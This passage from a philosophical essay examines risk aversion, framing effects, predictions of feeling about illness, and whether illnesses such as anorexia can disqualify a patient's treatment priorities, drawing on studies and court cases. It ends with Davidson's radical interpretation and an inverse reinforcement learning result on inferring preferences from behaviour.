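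| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| L2 | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| L4 | $1m | $1m | $1m |

If the number is 12 or higher, Maurice's decision makes no difference in either choice. If we cover the last column, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4, so it seems he should choose the same row both times. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this principle cancellation. Their main argument for it is that only one number will come up, so it is reasonable to consider each possibility separately.

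The American statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, at first made the same choices as Maurice. He changed his mind after setting out the gambles in a table like this one, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

Buchak thinks Maurice need not follow him. She compares two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by saying that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first, which is true only of Alice.

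In Buchak's view, people choosing under risk have to decide how much they value each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far they will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Her theory represents this last judgment with a risk function, *r*. For a gamble with two outcomes, expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus the possible gain multiplied by its probability, *p*. Buchak multiplies the gain by *r*(*p*) instead. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that the theory gives the same answers as expected utility when *r*(*p*) is simply *p*, while taking the square root of *p* produces a taste for risk and squaring it produces caution. If Bob squares probabilities, the coin toss is worth 0.5² × 100, or 25, which is less than a certain 50.

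When there are more than two outcomes, Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* describes the method as starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding the weighted value of each possible improvement. Suppose that Maurice also squares probabilities, and values $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2. L1 is then worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and L2 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. L3 gives him a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. L4 is worth 1, so each of his choices now has a higher value than its alternative.

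A formula that fits Maurice's choices doesn't prove that they are reasonable. Buchak argues that two people can value every sum of money alike, agree on every probability, and still have different strategies for getting what they want. Covering the table's last column also hides the fact that L4 guarantees Maurice $1 million and no other gamble guarantees him anything. The guarantee belongs to the gamble as a whole, so he can't see it by looking at one number at a time. A defender of cancellation can reply that the guarantee does nothing for Maurice once the number has come up. But he has to decide before then, and it is hard to see why it would be wrong for him to care about security when he chooses.

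Expected utility theory also has trouble with more ordinary caution. Buchak reports a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who, at any level of wealth, would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110. If diminishing utility explains their refusal, they must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so diminishing utility can't be the whole explanation.

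Caution like Maurice's is therefore a good candidate for a priority. Philosophers disagree about how to describe it. *What is risk aversion* argues against Buchak's theory, which implies that attitudes to risk are wholly distinct from people's other desires. On either view, Maurice's caution reflects how much security matters to him. It would be a mistake if he had misread the odds, or if, like Savage, he would abandon it on seeing the table.

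He would also be making a mistake if he thought of every option as either safe or dangerous. According to *Understanding patients' decisions* (1993), a review of psychological research, people sometimes do this and so undervalue a partial reduction in risk. For example, a patient might refuse a drug that would cut her chance of a stroke from 20% to 10% because she could still have a stroke. If she wants to avoid a stroke and has no other objection to the drug, Buchak's theory wouldn't justify her refusal, since even a very cautious person is better off with a higher chance of staying well.

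Patients can be reckless as well as cautious. Brock and Wartman discuss those who think a bad outcome "won't happen to me". In Lagay's summary, some of these patients deny the risk or hold magical beliefs about it, while others acknowledge the risk and choose to take it. Better information could help a patient who denies the risk, but a patient who knowingly accepts it may not be making a mistake.

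Caution and impatience often occur together in medicine. Surgery for lung cancer may give patients a better chance of living five years than radiotherapy, but some die from the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them very reluctant to risk dying immediately. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival figures, radiotherapy looked like the better treatment for several patients. They treated this reluctance as a priority, concluding that doctors should consider patients' attitudes as well as survival.

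### Sensitivity to wording

Four years later McNeil studied the same two treatments again and found choices that are harder to defend. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

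| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. The wording affected physicians no less than patients. Cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% apparently impressed people more than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

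Later work supports the general finding but raises doubts about the explanation. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, the Many Labs project, which repeats well-known psychology experiments, replicated a related framing effect but found it somewhat smaller. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) returns to the lung cancer problem because its results are the opposite of the usual pattern. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. We would therefore expect more people to choose surgery, the riskier option at first, after reading about deaths, but fewer did.

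The mortality figures are also easy to misread. Someone who doesn't realise that each figure includes the earlier deaths might add 10, 32 and 66 and conclude that surgery kills 108 people out of 100. That would be an ordinary mistake of fact, and we wouldn't need a special theory of framing to explain the person's choice.

For readers who understood both descriptions, the case against being swayed by wording is stronger than the case against Maurice. Tversky and Kahneman use the term invariance for the principle that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if a person would recognise on reflection that they describe the same problem. They point out that many theorists have rejected cancellation but all of them accept invariance. Maurice can explain why a guarantee matters to him, but it is hard to imagine a patient who has seen both descriptions saying that she wants surgery if 90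 people live and radiation if 10 people die.

A patient may still have a good reason to respond to a doctor's choice of words. If the doctor says that 10 people die rather than that 90 survive, the patient may reasonably take this as a warning. She is then responding to what she thinks the doctor believes, though she may be wrong about it. Nobody was giving such hints in the experiment, but patients are used to looking for them.

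The percentages also don't show that everyone who chose radiation after reading about deaths was mistaken. Different people read the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. If the groups were otherwise alike, the wording would change the choice of at least 26 people in every 100. The rest could have had settled priorities. Even for those 26, we can't say which description led them to the wrong choice. They may not yet have decided how much early risk they would accept for a better chance of living five years, in which case the wording didn't distort a settled priority.

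A doctor can give every patient both sets of figures. Brock and Wartman warn that doctors may contribute to irrational decisions by how they present the options, since a possible loss tends to influence patients more than a possible gain.

### Mistaken predictions of feeling

How much a patient values life with an illness depends partly on how they expect it to feel. Healthy people tend to expect it to feel worse than patients say it does. In 1978, patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed that it would be 0.39. The patients might have understated how bad they felt, or might have remembered their better moments more easily.

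Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested this by measuring moods as they happened. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments during the day, usually once every 90 minutes, and asked them to rate their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards the healthy group read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their own moods would be if they had lived that way for at least a year.

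The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The healthy people had predicted that their average on dialysis would be −0.38, so they expected to feel bad more than good, when the patients mostly felt good. The patients also misjudged, thinking their average would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 the healthy people reported.

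Patients in the study may have lowered their standards and started to call an average afternoon pleasant, although Riis and colleagues doubt this because other research has found the same gap with more precise scales. Only 35% of the eligible patients they approached agreed to take part, but most of those who declined answered a short questionnaire and reported similar moods. The study also could not include anyone who had found dialysis unbearable and given it up. Everyone in it had been on dialysis for at least three months, and the average was more than three years. C, the patient in the King's College Hospital case, had been on dialysis for only a few weeks, while she was also recovering from liver damage.

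It is easy to mistake a wrong prediction of this kind for a priority. In the operation example, one patient rated life with the disability at 0.4 and refused. If this patient expected to be miserable, but would have said 0.6 after learning how patients with the disability usually feel, the operation would have been worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, more than the 0.5 for life without treatment. By the correction test, the refusal would then have depended on a mistake.

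But people value more than mood. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that meaning, achievement and identity matter too, and that people may fear illness because of how it would affect these. A concert pianist who loses the use of one hand may be cheerful again within two years and still think that she has lost what mattered most to her. If she would give up a great deal to avoid losing the use of her hand, evidence about other patients' moods would not show that she was wrong. Economists face the same problem when they measure welfare. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, discuss whether public policy should rely on what people choose or on how they feel as they live their lives.

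We can separate mistakes from priorities by asking what the person expects to be bad about the illness. "I would be wretched every day" is a prediction that evidence can correct, but someone who says "I would never play again" may be entirely right about the facts. Most people would probably say both, so evidence should change only part of their estimate.

### Showing people their own conflicts

Economists have traditionally inferred what people prefer from what they choose, which makes it hard to call any choice a mistake. In Caltech's *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics*, the economist Kirby Nielsen says that telling someone who bought apples that they really prefer oranges "sounds crazy". Recent research allows for mistakes more readily. Sprenger (2026) lists choice reversals and violations of the rules of rational choice among the signs researchers use to detect choices people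 could improve.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people judge their own choices. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by the choice after understanding what both imply. Their main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who made choices about lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

The participants first considered six rules, which economists call axioms. One was transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Another was independence, the rule that Maurice breaks. Under independence, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both have been mixed in the same proportion with a third. For each rule, participants decided whether to have choices made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision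 might affect their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to see whether people would accept any rule that an experimenter offered.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, many designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made. Participants could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

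Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each of the six rules, and 60% accepted all six. On average, only 11% accepted the opposite rules. But accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Conflicts shown to participants | Changed the choice to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
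|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Independence, in the laboratory (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| The opposite of independence, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

The last two rows come from a shorter online experiment with 500 people.

### What does a revision prove?

When someone changes a choice after seeing that it breaks their own rule, the change is some evidence that the original choice was a mistake. They had more information the second time, and they decided by their own values, which is an advantage over asking observers what the person ought to prefer. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% in this way, but they don't conclude that breaking the rules is always a mistake.

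People may also change a choice because a rule makes a hard decision easier. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed all of them to what the rule recommended. If this person was almost indifferent between the options, the rule may have helped them decide without correcting a mistake.

The online results for the opposite rules suggest that some people will change their choices to fit whatever rule they have in front of them, which is another reason for caution. In that experiment, people who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, the same percentage as for independence itself. The laboratory results were more favourable to the standard rules. Across all the rules, participants there changed their choices to fit an opposite rule in only 20% of conflicts.

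Dropping the rule can be as informative as changing the choice. Someone who accepts independence in the abstract, sees that it would make them give up a guaranteed prize, and keeps the prize has learned that the rule didn't express what they care about. In the online experiment, participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%), while those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices. This counts against the idea that people keep cautious choices only because they haven't thought about them, though it doesn't prove that the careful thinkers were right.

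People who keep both the rule and the choice are the hardest to interpret. They may think that the rule is a good guide with some exceptions. But participants left 49% of conflicts unresolved even when the rule was simply to choose a lottery with a better chance of a larger prize. Few people would defend breaking that rule, so many of these participants were probably tired or confused. In a version of the experiment that charged $1 for choosing without the rule, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

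A revision is evidence about the person who made it, but we can't extend the result to everyone who makes the same choice. Savage looked at the table and decided he had been wrong. If Maurice understands the table equally well and still wants his guaranteed million, we have no good reason to say that Savage's correction applies to him too.

### Fear, and choices that make no sense

Without running a laboratory experiment, doctors can point out a conflict and ask what the patient wants to do about it. Brock and Wartman's advice about fear shows how this might work. Some patients delay a test because they dread the result, or refuse an operation because they are terrified of being cut open. Brock and Wartman think doctors should respect how much these patients value avoiding pain, while helping them overcome unrealistic fears. A patient who expects to wake up during surgery needs to hear how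 rarely that happens. If she would then agree to the operation, she had been refusing because of the exaggerated fear.

Brock and Wartman say that doctors should try to persuade competent patients to change irrational decisions, but must respect the decision if noncoercive persuasion fails. They find choices that seem to make no sense the most troubling. Doctors generally accept such a choice when it follows from a recognised religious or cultural belief, as when a patient refuses blood. Otherwise, Brock and Wartman want the doctor to find out whether the patient strongly holds an unusual value, or whether a treatable condition such as depression has distorted the patient's values. A depressed patient might know the odds, predict her feelings accurately and choose the same way however the doctor words the question, so the corrections that could help Maya or a frightened surgical patient would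 not help her.

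## Can illness or grave harm disqualify a person's priorities?

Anorexia nervosa is a mental illness in which people eat too little, usually because they are intensely afraid of gaining weight, and sometimes starve themselves to death. Some patients know exactly what is happening and still refuse treatment. Better information won't change their minds, because they have no false beliefs to correct. But their illness may be the reason they care so much about being thin, and many people think this gives doctors grounds to overrule their refusal.

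*Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins 2023) describes an imaginary patient, Terence, who was diagnosed with anorexia two years ago. He was stable for a while but is losing weight again, and he will probably die unless he lets doctors feed him. He knows that he is ill and extremely thin and that he may die, and he says he would rather die than put on weight. He sounds a lot like Ruth, who would rather die than lose her looks, but unlike him she has no mental illness.

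### What patients with anorexia understand

A small study has strongly influenced the philosophical debate about patients like Terence. Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also assessed the patients with the MacCAT-T, a structured interview based on the American four-abilities model. According to Hawkins, all ten counted as competent. Two clearly failed to appreciate their situation, but the rest seemed to know they were ill and were simply unwilling to gain weight. One said death was preferable.

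Ten patients are too few to show how common this is. A larger study by Isis Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women with anorexia, who on average were 27 years old and had been ill for almost nine years. Psychiatrists judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T gave similar totals. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites these figures as evidence against the assumption that everyone with anorexia lacks capacity.

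Doctors often suspect that a patient's choice is due to the illness. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents agreed that a refusal of treatment is due to the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. But in Takimoto's (2022) survey of doctors who treat eating disorders, *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, only 23% in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the United States thought these patients lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions. The surveys asked different doctors different questions, so we can't compare the percentages directly. Still, a doctor could believe, without contradiction, that a refusal comes from an illness and that the patient has the right to refuse.

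### A Local Authority v E

In 2012 Mr Justice Peter Jackson had to decide whether doctors could feed a 32-year-old woman, known as E, by force. E was a former medical student with very severe anorexia who had almost stopped eating. Jackson accepted that she could understand and retain the relevant information and communicate a decision. But he found that she was so afraid of gaining weight that she couldn't weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. He said her compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". He ruled that she lacked capacity and that forced feeding was in her best interests.

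The Mental Capacity Act also requires an impairment, but this is rarely in doubt in such cases. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) notes that anorexia counts as an impairment of the mind under the Act. So E's case depended on what it means to be unable to weigh something.

If one consideration overrides all others for someone, that isn't enough to show that they can't weigh them. Many Jehovah's Witnesses would let nothing outweigh the ban on blood, and C was free to give her prognosis no weight. To distinguish E from C, a judge has to find that E's fear prevented her from weighing her other concerns against it, and not just that it outweighed them.

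Arguments about capacity can easily become circular. Jackson acknowledged that a patient with severe anorexia may prove that she lacks capacity simply by deciding not to eat. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that assessors presume incapacity because the patient has anorexia and don't engage with her own reasons. An assessor can avoid this circularity by looking for evidence besides the refusal, such as a patient saying that she wants to eat but panics whenever she tries.

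### Depression and the future

Some depressed patients refuse treatment because they think they will never feel better. If the illness prevents them from believing anything else, the Act can already deal with the case. A patient who accepts that she will probably recover but doesn't care is a harder case. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016) report in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* that depressed people may become largely indifferent to their own welfare, and may even welcome death.

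Her indifference is a little like that of Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but hers covers her whole future and probably has a treatable cause. Some writers in Hermann and colleagues' review think that such indifference undermines capacity. But Jodi Halpern thinks others should respect the choice of a depressed patient who still responds to evidence, even if he undervalues his life.

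Halpern's rule has the advantage that assessors don't have to decide how much a life is worth. But it could leave a patient free to die because of a mood that would have lifted in two months. A rule that discounted hopelessness would wrongly override the choices of some terminally ill patients, who are right to have little hope.

### Should priorities caused by an illness count?

Tan and her colleagues proposed the term "pathological values" for priorities that come from a disorder rather than from the person. On this view, the importance Terence places on thinness comes from his anorexia, so his refusal isn't really his own. Hermann and colleagues mention as a reason for this view that the priority is likely to disappear when the illness does.

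This resembles the correction test, except that we take away an illness instead of a mistake, and removing it may change the person's priorities. We need to know what the patient would care about if she were well. Her family can probably tell us if she is 20 and fell ill at 18, but nobody can if she is 35 and fell ill at 12, because she has never been a healthy adult. Some patients can no longer imagine themselves without the illness.

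A woman who no longer worries about her weight after recovering may be glad that doctors overruled her, which seems to support the proposal. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women and cites earlier research suggesting that patients can change their minds about compulsion afterwards. This evidence matters, but researchers can't interview patients who died, and they may have trouble reaching those who avoid doctors because of how they were treated. A change of mind also doesn't prove that the earlier priority wasn't the patient's own, since healthy people change their priorities too.

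The proposal may also discriminate against people with mental illnesses. Everybody's priorities have causes. Ruth may have learned to prize her looks from her mother or from magazines, but nobody asks her to show that her priorities came from a respectable source. After a severe depression, a man might care less about his career and more about his friends, and it would be absurd to discount these priorities because an illness caused them. Supporters of the proposal presumably object to the priority in anorexia partly because it is so bad for the patient. If so, they need to defend that judgment as well as their claim about causes.

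Grisso and Appelbaum (2006), replying in *Appreciating anorexia*, preferred to keep the existing four abilities. According to Hermann and colleagues, they argued that the appreciation test already covers the distorted beliefs many patients with anorexia have, such as thinking they are fat when they are emaciated. The test does cover such beliefs, but Terence knows how thin he is. Hermann and colleagues think Grisso and Appelbaum blurred the difference between what patients believe and what they value.

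### Is valuing an ability?

Another proposal is to test whether patients can use their priorities, without judging what those priorities are. *The ability to value* (2024) adds a fifth ability to the American list of four. To have it, a person must have values and be able to access them, reason with them about what to do, and act on the result.

*The ability to value* applies this to patients with anorexia who have conflicting values. A patient may care enormously about being thin and also not want to die or suffer the physical effects of starvation. Such a conflict is not unusual. But suppose she thinks it over, decides that finishing her degree matters more to her than her weight, and still can't make herself eat. She is then unable to act on her own reasoning, just as a patient with a needle phobia may be unable to stay for an injection he wants. If she can't even think about the degree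 when food is in front of her, she has lost access to something she values.

The proposal works fairly well for long illness, because an assessor doesn't have to guess what the patient would have been like without it. Recovery would mean being able to use her other priorities again. The proposal also applies to everyone, whatever their diagnosis, although a strict version could exclude some disabled people. Someone with dementia may no longer have a settled set of values, but may show very clearly what they like and dislike. Hermann and colleagues report a similar worry that tests of emotional capacity would count against autistic people who make decisions unemotionally.

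However, Terence might pass. He values thinness, knows that he does, works out what it requires and acts accordingly. A defender of the proposal could reply that Terence has lost access to everything else he used to care about. But he may have thought about those things and decided that they matter less. An assessor would still have to find out which is true, and the psychiatrists in C's case disagreed about a very similar question.

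### The true self

In *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) suggest that we react to Terence much as people do when they excuse a friend's behaviour by blaming drink or grief. We think he isn't himself, and that the person he really is would choose to live. On this view, a decision deserves respect if it reflects the person's true self.

Toomey and colleagues found that many ordinary people think roughly this way. In one study, they told Americans about a character with substantial cognitive decline who expressed a wish to have or refuse treatment. Most participants would have followed the wish, even though the character would lack capacity by traditional tests. Participants who thought the character was still their true self were more likely to support following it. Toomey and colleagues accept that this common view may be wrong.

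The findings suggest that the true-self view could protect some disabled people. For example, a woman with dementia might keep a say in her treatment after failing a cognitive test. The view works less well for long illnesses. In research that Hermann and colleagues cite, many patients with anorexia distinguished their real self from an anorexic one, but others experienced the illness as part of a single self. If a patient in the second group says the illness is part of who she is, it is hard to see how a doctor could know better. Her recovery wouldn't settle the question either, since it may create a new self rather than restore an earlier one.

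Observers also risk finding what they hope to find. Research by the psychologist George Newman and his colleagues suggests that people tend to see in someone's true self the qualities they themselves approve of. A doctor who thinks that living matters more than being thin will therefore tend to believe that, deep down, Terence thinks so too. The doctor may well be right that living matters more, but Terence's true self isn't independent evidence for it.

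### Can the harm itself count against a patient?

All three proposals look for something wrong with how the patient came to have a priority or how they use it. Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022), in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, argue that we should also look at what the choice will do to the patient. They think C, who refused dialysis and died, was not competent to refuse it, partly because of the harm refusing would do her.

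They distinguish a person's decision-making abilities from competence, which means having enough of those abilities for a particular decision. They compare this to a piece of wood. We can measure its length, but whether it is long enough depends on what we need it for. Likewise, we can describe how C thought about dialysis, but we can't say whether she thought well enough without considering what was at stake.

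Pickering and colleagues' main example is the climate activist Greta Thunberg. C's psychiatrists described her thinking as rigid, black and white, and catastrophic. Pickering and colleagues suggest that the same words fit Thunberg, who has said that Asperger's syndrome helps her see things in black and white. Yet nobody thinks she is incompetent to devote her life to climate activism. If the two women think in similar ways and only one is incompetent, something other than how they think must explain the difference, and Pickering and colleagues say it is the harm.

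They don't claim that a harmful choice proves incompetence by itself, since competence would then protect only choices that other people approve of. They also accept that risky decisions aren't always more complicated than safe ones. In their account, the assessor first judges that the choice is seriously harmful and that the person had a reasonable alternative. The assessor then looks for an unusual way of thinking that explains the choice, and decides whether the person's abilities were good enough for a choice that harmful.

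The Thunberg example shows that "rigid" and "black and white" are poor grounds for taking away someone's right to decide. But there are other explanations of the difference between the two women. The psychiatrists' real worry was that C couldn't take in good news about her kidneys. Thunberg would be similar only if she couldn't take in good news about the climate, and nothing in the comparison suggests this. An assessor therefore doesn't have to decide how harmful a choice is before asking whether the person responds to evidence.

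Pickering and colleagues also argue that MacDonald considered C's welfare despite saying that it was irrelevant. He noted that her doctors had not always been optimistic, and concluded that her fears weren't irrational. They take this to mean that her refusal was easier to accept because dialysis offered her less. A simpler reading is that the judge had to find out what C had been told because the hospital claimed that she couldn't use that information.

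The proposal would also risk including people whom Pickering and colleagues probably don't want to include. A Jehovah's Witness may think about blood in a rigid, black-and-white way, and refusing it may kill her. If we say that she isn't harmed because obeying God matters more to her than living, we have judged the harm by her own priorities, and C could ask for the same treatment.

Pickering and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that societies already restrict people for their own good, for example with seat-belt laws. But wearing a seat belt is a small inconvenience compared with being sedated for dialysis, and seat-belt laws apply to everyone.

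### What counts as harm to C?

Schantz and Fox object in *The Nature of Harm* that a judge can't use harm to assess C without knowing what harm is. They apply four philosophical theories of harm to her refusal and get conflicting answers.

| Theory | What harms a person | Was C harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Feinberg | Being made worse off than they would otherwise have been | Arguably yes, by refusing |
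| Judith Jarvis Thomson | Being prevented from being in a better state | Yes, by refusing |
| Seana Shiffrin | Being in a state that conflicts with their will | No, because she chose to refuse and accepted the consequences |
| James Woodward | A violation of their rights or of an obligation owed to them | Plausibly yes, whether doctors let her die or treated her by force |

On Shiffrin's theory, we have to know what C wanted before we can say whether she was harmed, so harm can't be an independent test of what she wanted. On Woodward's theory, both options harm her, so the harm would count against her competence whatever she chose. Schantz and Fox note that a defender of Pickering could reply that dying is worse than having one's rights violated. But that reply assumes we can say objectively which harm is worse.

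Their conclusion that we must first understand the nature of harm is too strong. Courts award damages for injuries every day without settling what harm is, because almost everyone agrees that a broken leg is bad for the person who has it. People disagree about C because they disagree about whether her own priorities determine what is good for her. Feinberg's and Thomson's theories don't avoid this disagreement, since both require us to judge whether C would have been better off on dialysis, and C thought she wouldn't be.

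Another published reply, *Against Over-Protectionism*, accepts that riskier decisions call for clearer evidence of capacity but not for stricter criteria. A doctor might ask more questions before accepting C's refusal than before letting her skip breakfast, but would look for the same abilities in both cases. This is sensible as advice about how carefully to check, but if it meant that patients had to prove capacity, it would conflict with the Act's presumption that they have it.

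### Hawkins's two requirements

Hawkins agrees that welfare can matter, but she thinks relying on harm alone would restrict people's freedom too much. She defines capacity as the ability to look after one's own interests at least as well as most people can. She would keep the four American abilities and add a rule for a few difficult cases. A patient who has all four would still lack capacity for a decision if there is good evidence that they are making a serious mistake about their own welfare, and if they also have a condition known to make such mistakes more likely.

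Hawkins calls these "prudential mistakes", as distinct from mistakes of fact or inference. She judges welfare by how happy a life would be, how far the person could engage with the people and projects that matter to them, and how much they would suffer. The assessor has to consider these from the patient's point of view as it is likely to develop, so the patient's present priorities are not decisive. Choosing death is a serious mistake if the patient's future would otherwise contain significantly more good than bad. The patient would keep the right to decide unless several trained people agreed that the choice was such a mistake.

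Her other example is Donna, an artist in her fifties who has diabetes. She has already lost one leg and adjusted well, and she goes into hospital calmly to lose the other. After the operation she refuses antibiotics and says doctors should let any infection kill her. Her husband has just told her he is leaving. Donna understands her options, but she is in shock and gives no weight to a future in which she would still have her art and her friends. Hawkins thinks that both Donna and Terence would meet her two requirements.

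Hawkins's proposal deals with long illness better than the pathological values view does. Terence fell ill recently and has a good chance of full recovery. Many people with severe, long-lasting anorexia have little chance of recovering fully and report a low quality of life. Hawkins claims only that refusing treatment isn't clearly bad for them, not that it would be good, so they would keep the right to refuse. Oddly, a patient could gain this right by staying ill for longer. But the proposal is about what the patient stands to lose, which can change even if the patient's priority doesn't.

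C would probably have kept her right to refuse too. It wasn't clear that a disorder explained her thinking, and it would have been hard to show that she would come to enjoy a life she thought had lost its sparkle. Hawkins and Pickering could therefore disagree about C, although both consider her welfare.

Discrimination is a more serious problem. Suppose that Ruth and Terence would both have thirty good years after treatment, and both would rather die than change how they look. Under Hawkins's rule, doctors could overrule Terence but not Ruth, because only Terence has a condition that makes such mistakes more likely. Hawkins replies that ordinary adults must be free to make even disastrous mistakes, and that a diagnosis alone is never enough to overrule someone. Requiring more than a diagnosis is better than presuming that everyone with anorexia lacks capacity. But doctors would still be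 overruling Terence partly because of how other people with his illness tend to choose. Hawkins also admits that researchers would first have to show that people with such conditions make more of these mistakes.

Some disability advocates would reject any rule of this kind. Pickering and colleagues report that the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds that nobody lacks capacity if they receive enough support. That would rule out overriding Terence, and perhaps also E. By contrast, *The values and rules of capacity assessments* argues that assessors can't avoid judging a patient's values, and recommends an openly evaluative test that is biased against serious prudential mistakes. Openness would at least let patients challenge the judgment, which is much harder when a judge thinks a patient is throwing away a good life but writes only that the patient can't weigh information.

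Hawkins's proposal relies on assessors to predict how patients will later see their lives. Largent (2024), in *Capacity, Disability, and Hedonic Adaptation*, recalls the case of Dax Cowart, who was burned over 65% of his body in a propane explosion in 1973. He repeatedly asked his doctors to let him die, and a psychiatrist found that he had capacity, but the doctors treated him against his will for months. He lost his sight and the use of his hands. He later attempted suicide, but he also became a lawyer and married several times. An assessor who had foreseen the better parts of that life might have judged his refusal a serious prudential mistake. Cowart came to value his life, but he continued to argue that his doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

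## Can an observer tell which kind of choice it is?

An assessor deciding whether Terence may refuse treatment for anorexia may need to know whether he has lost touch with everything else he cared about or has decided that it matters less. Nobody can observe this directly, so the assessor has to infer what Terence believes, how he reasons and what he cares about from what he says and does. Many answers can fit the same behaviour, so the assessor needs a way to choose between them.

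### One refusal, many explanations

The American philosopher Donald Davidson examined an extreme form of this problem. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker and at first knows neither the speaker's language nor anything about their state of mind. He called the interpreter's task radical interpretation. It is difficult partly because beliefs and desires jointly produce choices. An interpreter who sees only the choice can't work out what the speaker wants without assuming something about what the speaker believes, or vice versa.

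The three patients who refuse an operation raise the same problem on a small scale. Write *s* for the chance of survival a patient believes in and *u*, as before, for the value they place on life with the disability. If the patient reasons soundly, a refusal shows only that

*s* × *u* < 0.5

Patient A's figures (0.5 and 0.8) satisfy this, and so do Patient C's (0.9 and 0.4). A surgeon who assumes that all her patients believe the 90% figure will conclude that anyone who refuses has a *u* below about 0.56, which is false of Patient A. A surgeon who assumes that all his patients share his own *u* of 0.8 will conclude that anyone who refuses puts the chance of survival below 62.5%, which is false of Patient C.

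Watching more choices may not help. Suppose that A distrusts surgeons and always takes the chance of survival to be five-ninths of the rate they quote, so that 90% becomes 50%. If a surgeon quotes a rate of *q*, the operation is worth 5/9 × *q* × 0.8 to A, or about 0.44*q*. It is worth the same to a patient who trusts the surgeon completely and has a *u* of about 0.44. If the two patients also rate life without treatment alike, they will make the same choice whatever rate the surgeon quotes and however ill they become, even though only A is making a mistake.

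### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Most such programs assume that people choose well, or at least that their errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a program could learn without that assumption.

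In their model, a person has a reward function, *R*, which gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. The person also has a planner, *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's intelligence, together with their biases and errors. If π stands for what the person would do in every possible situation, then

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. The observer only has to split π into a planner and a reward function. They prove that every reward function fits π, given the right planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

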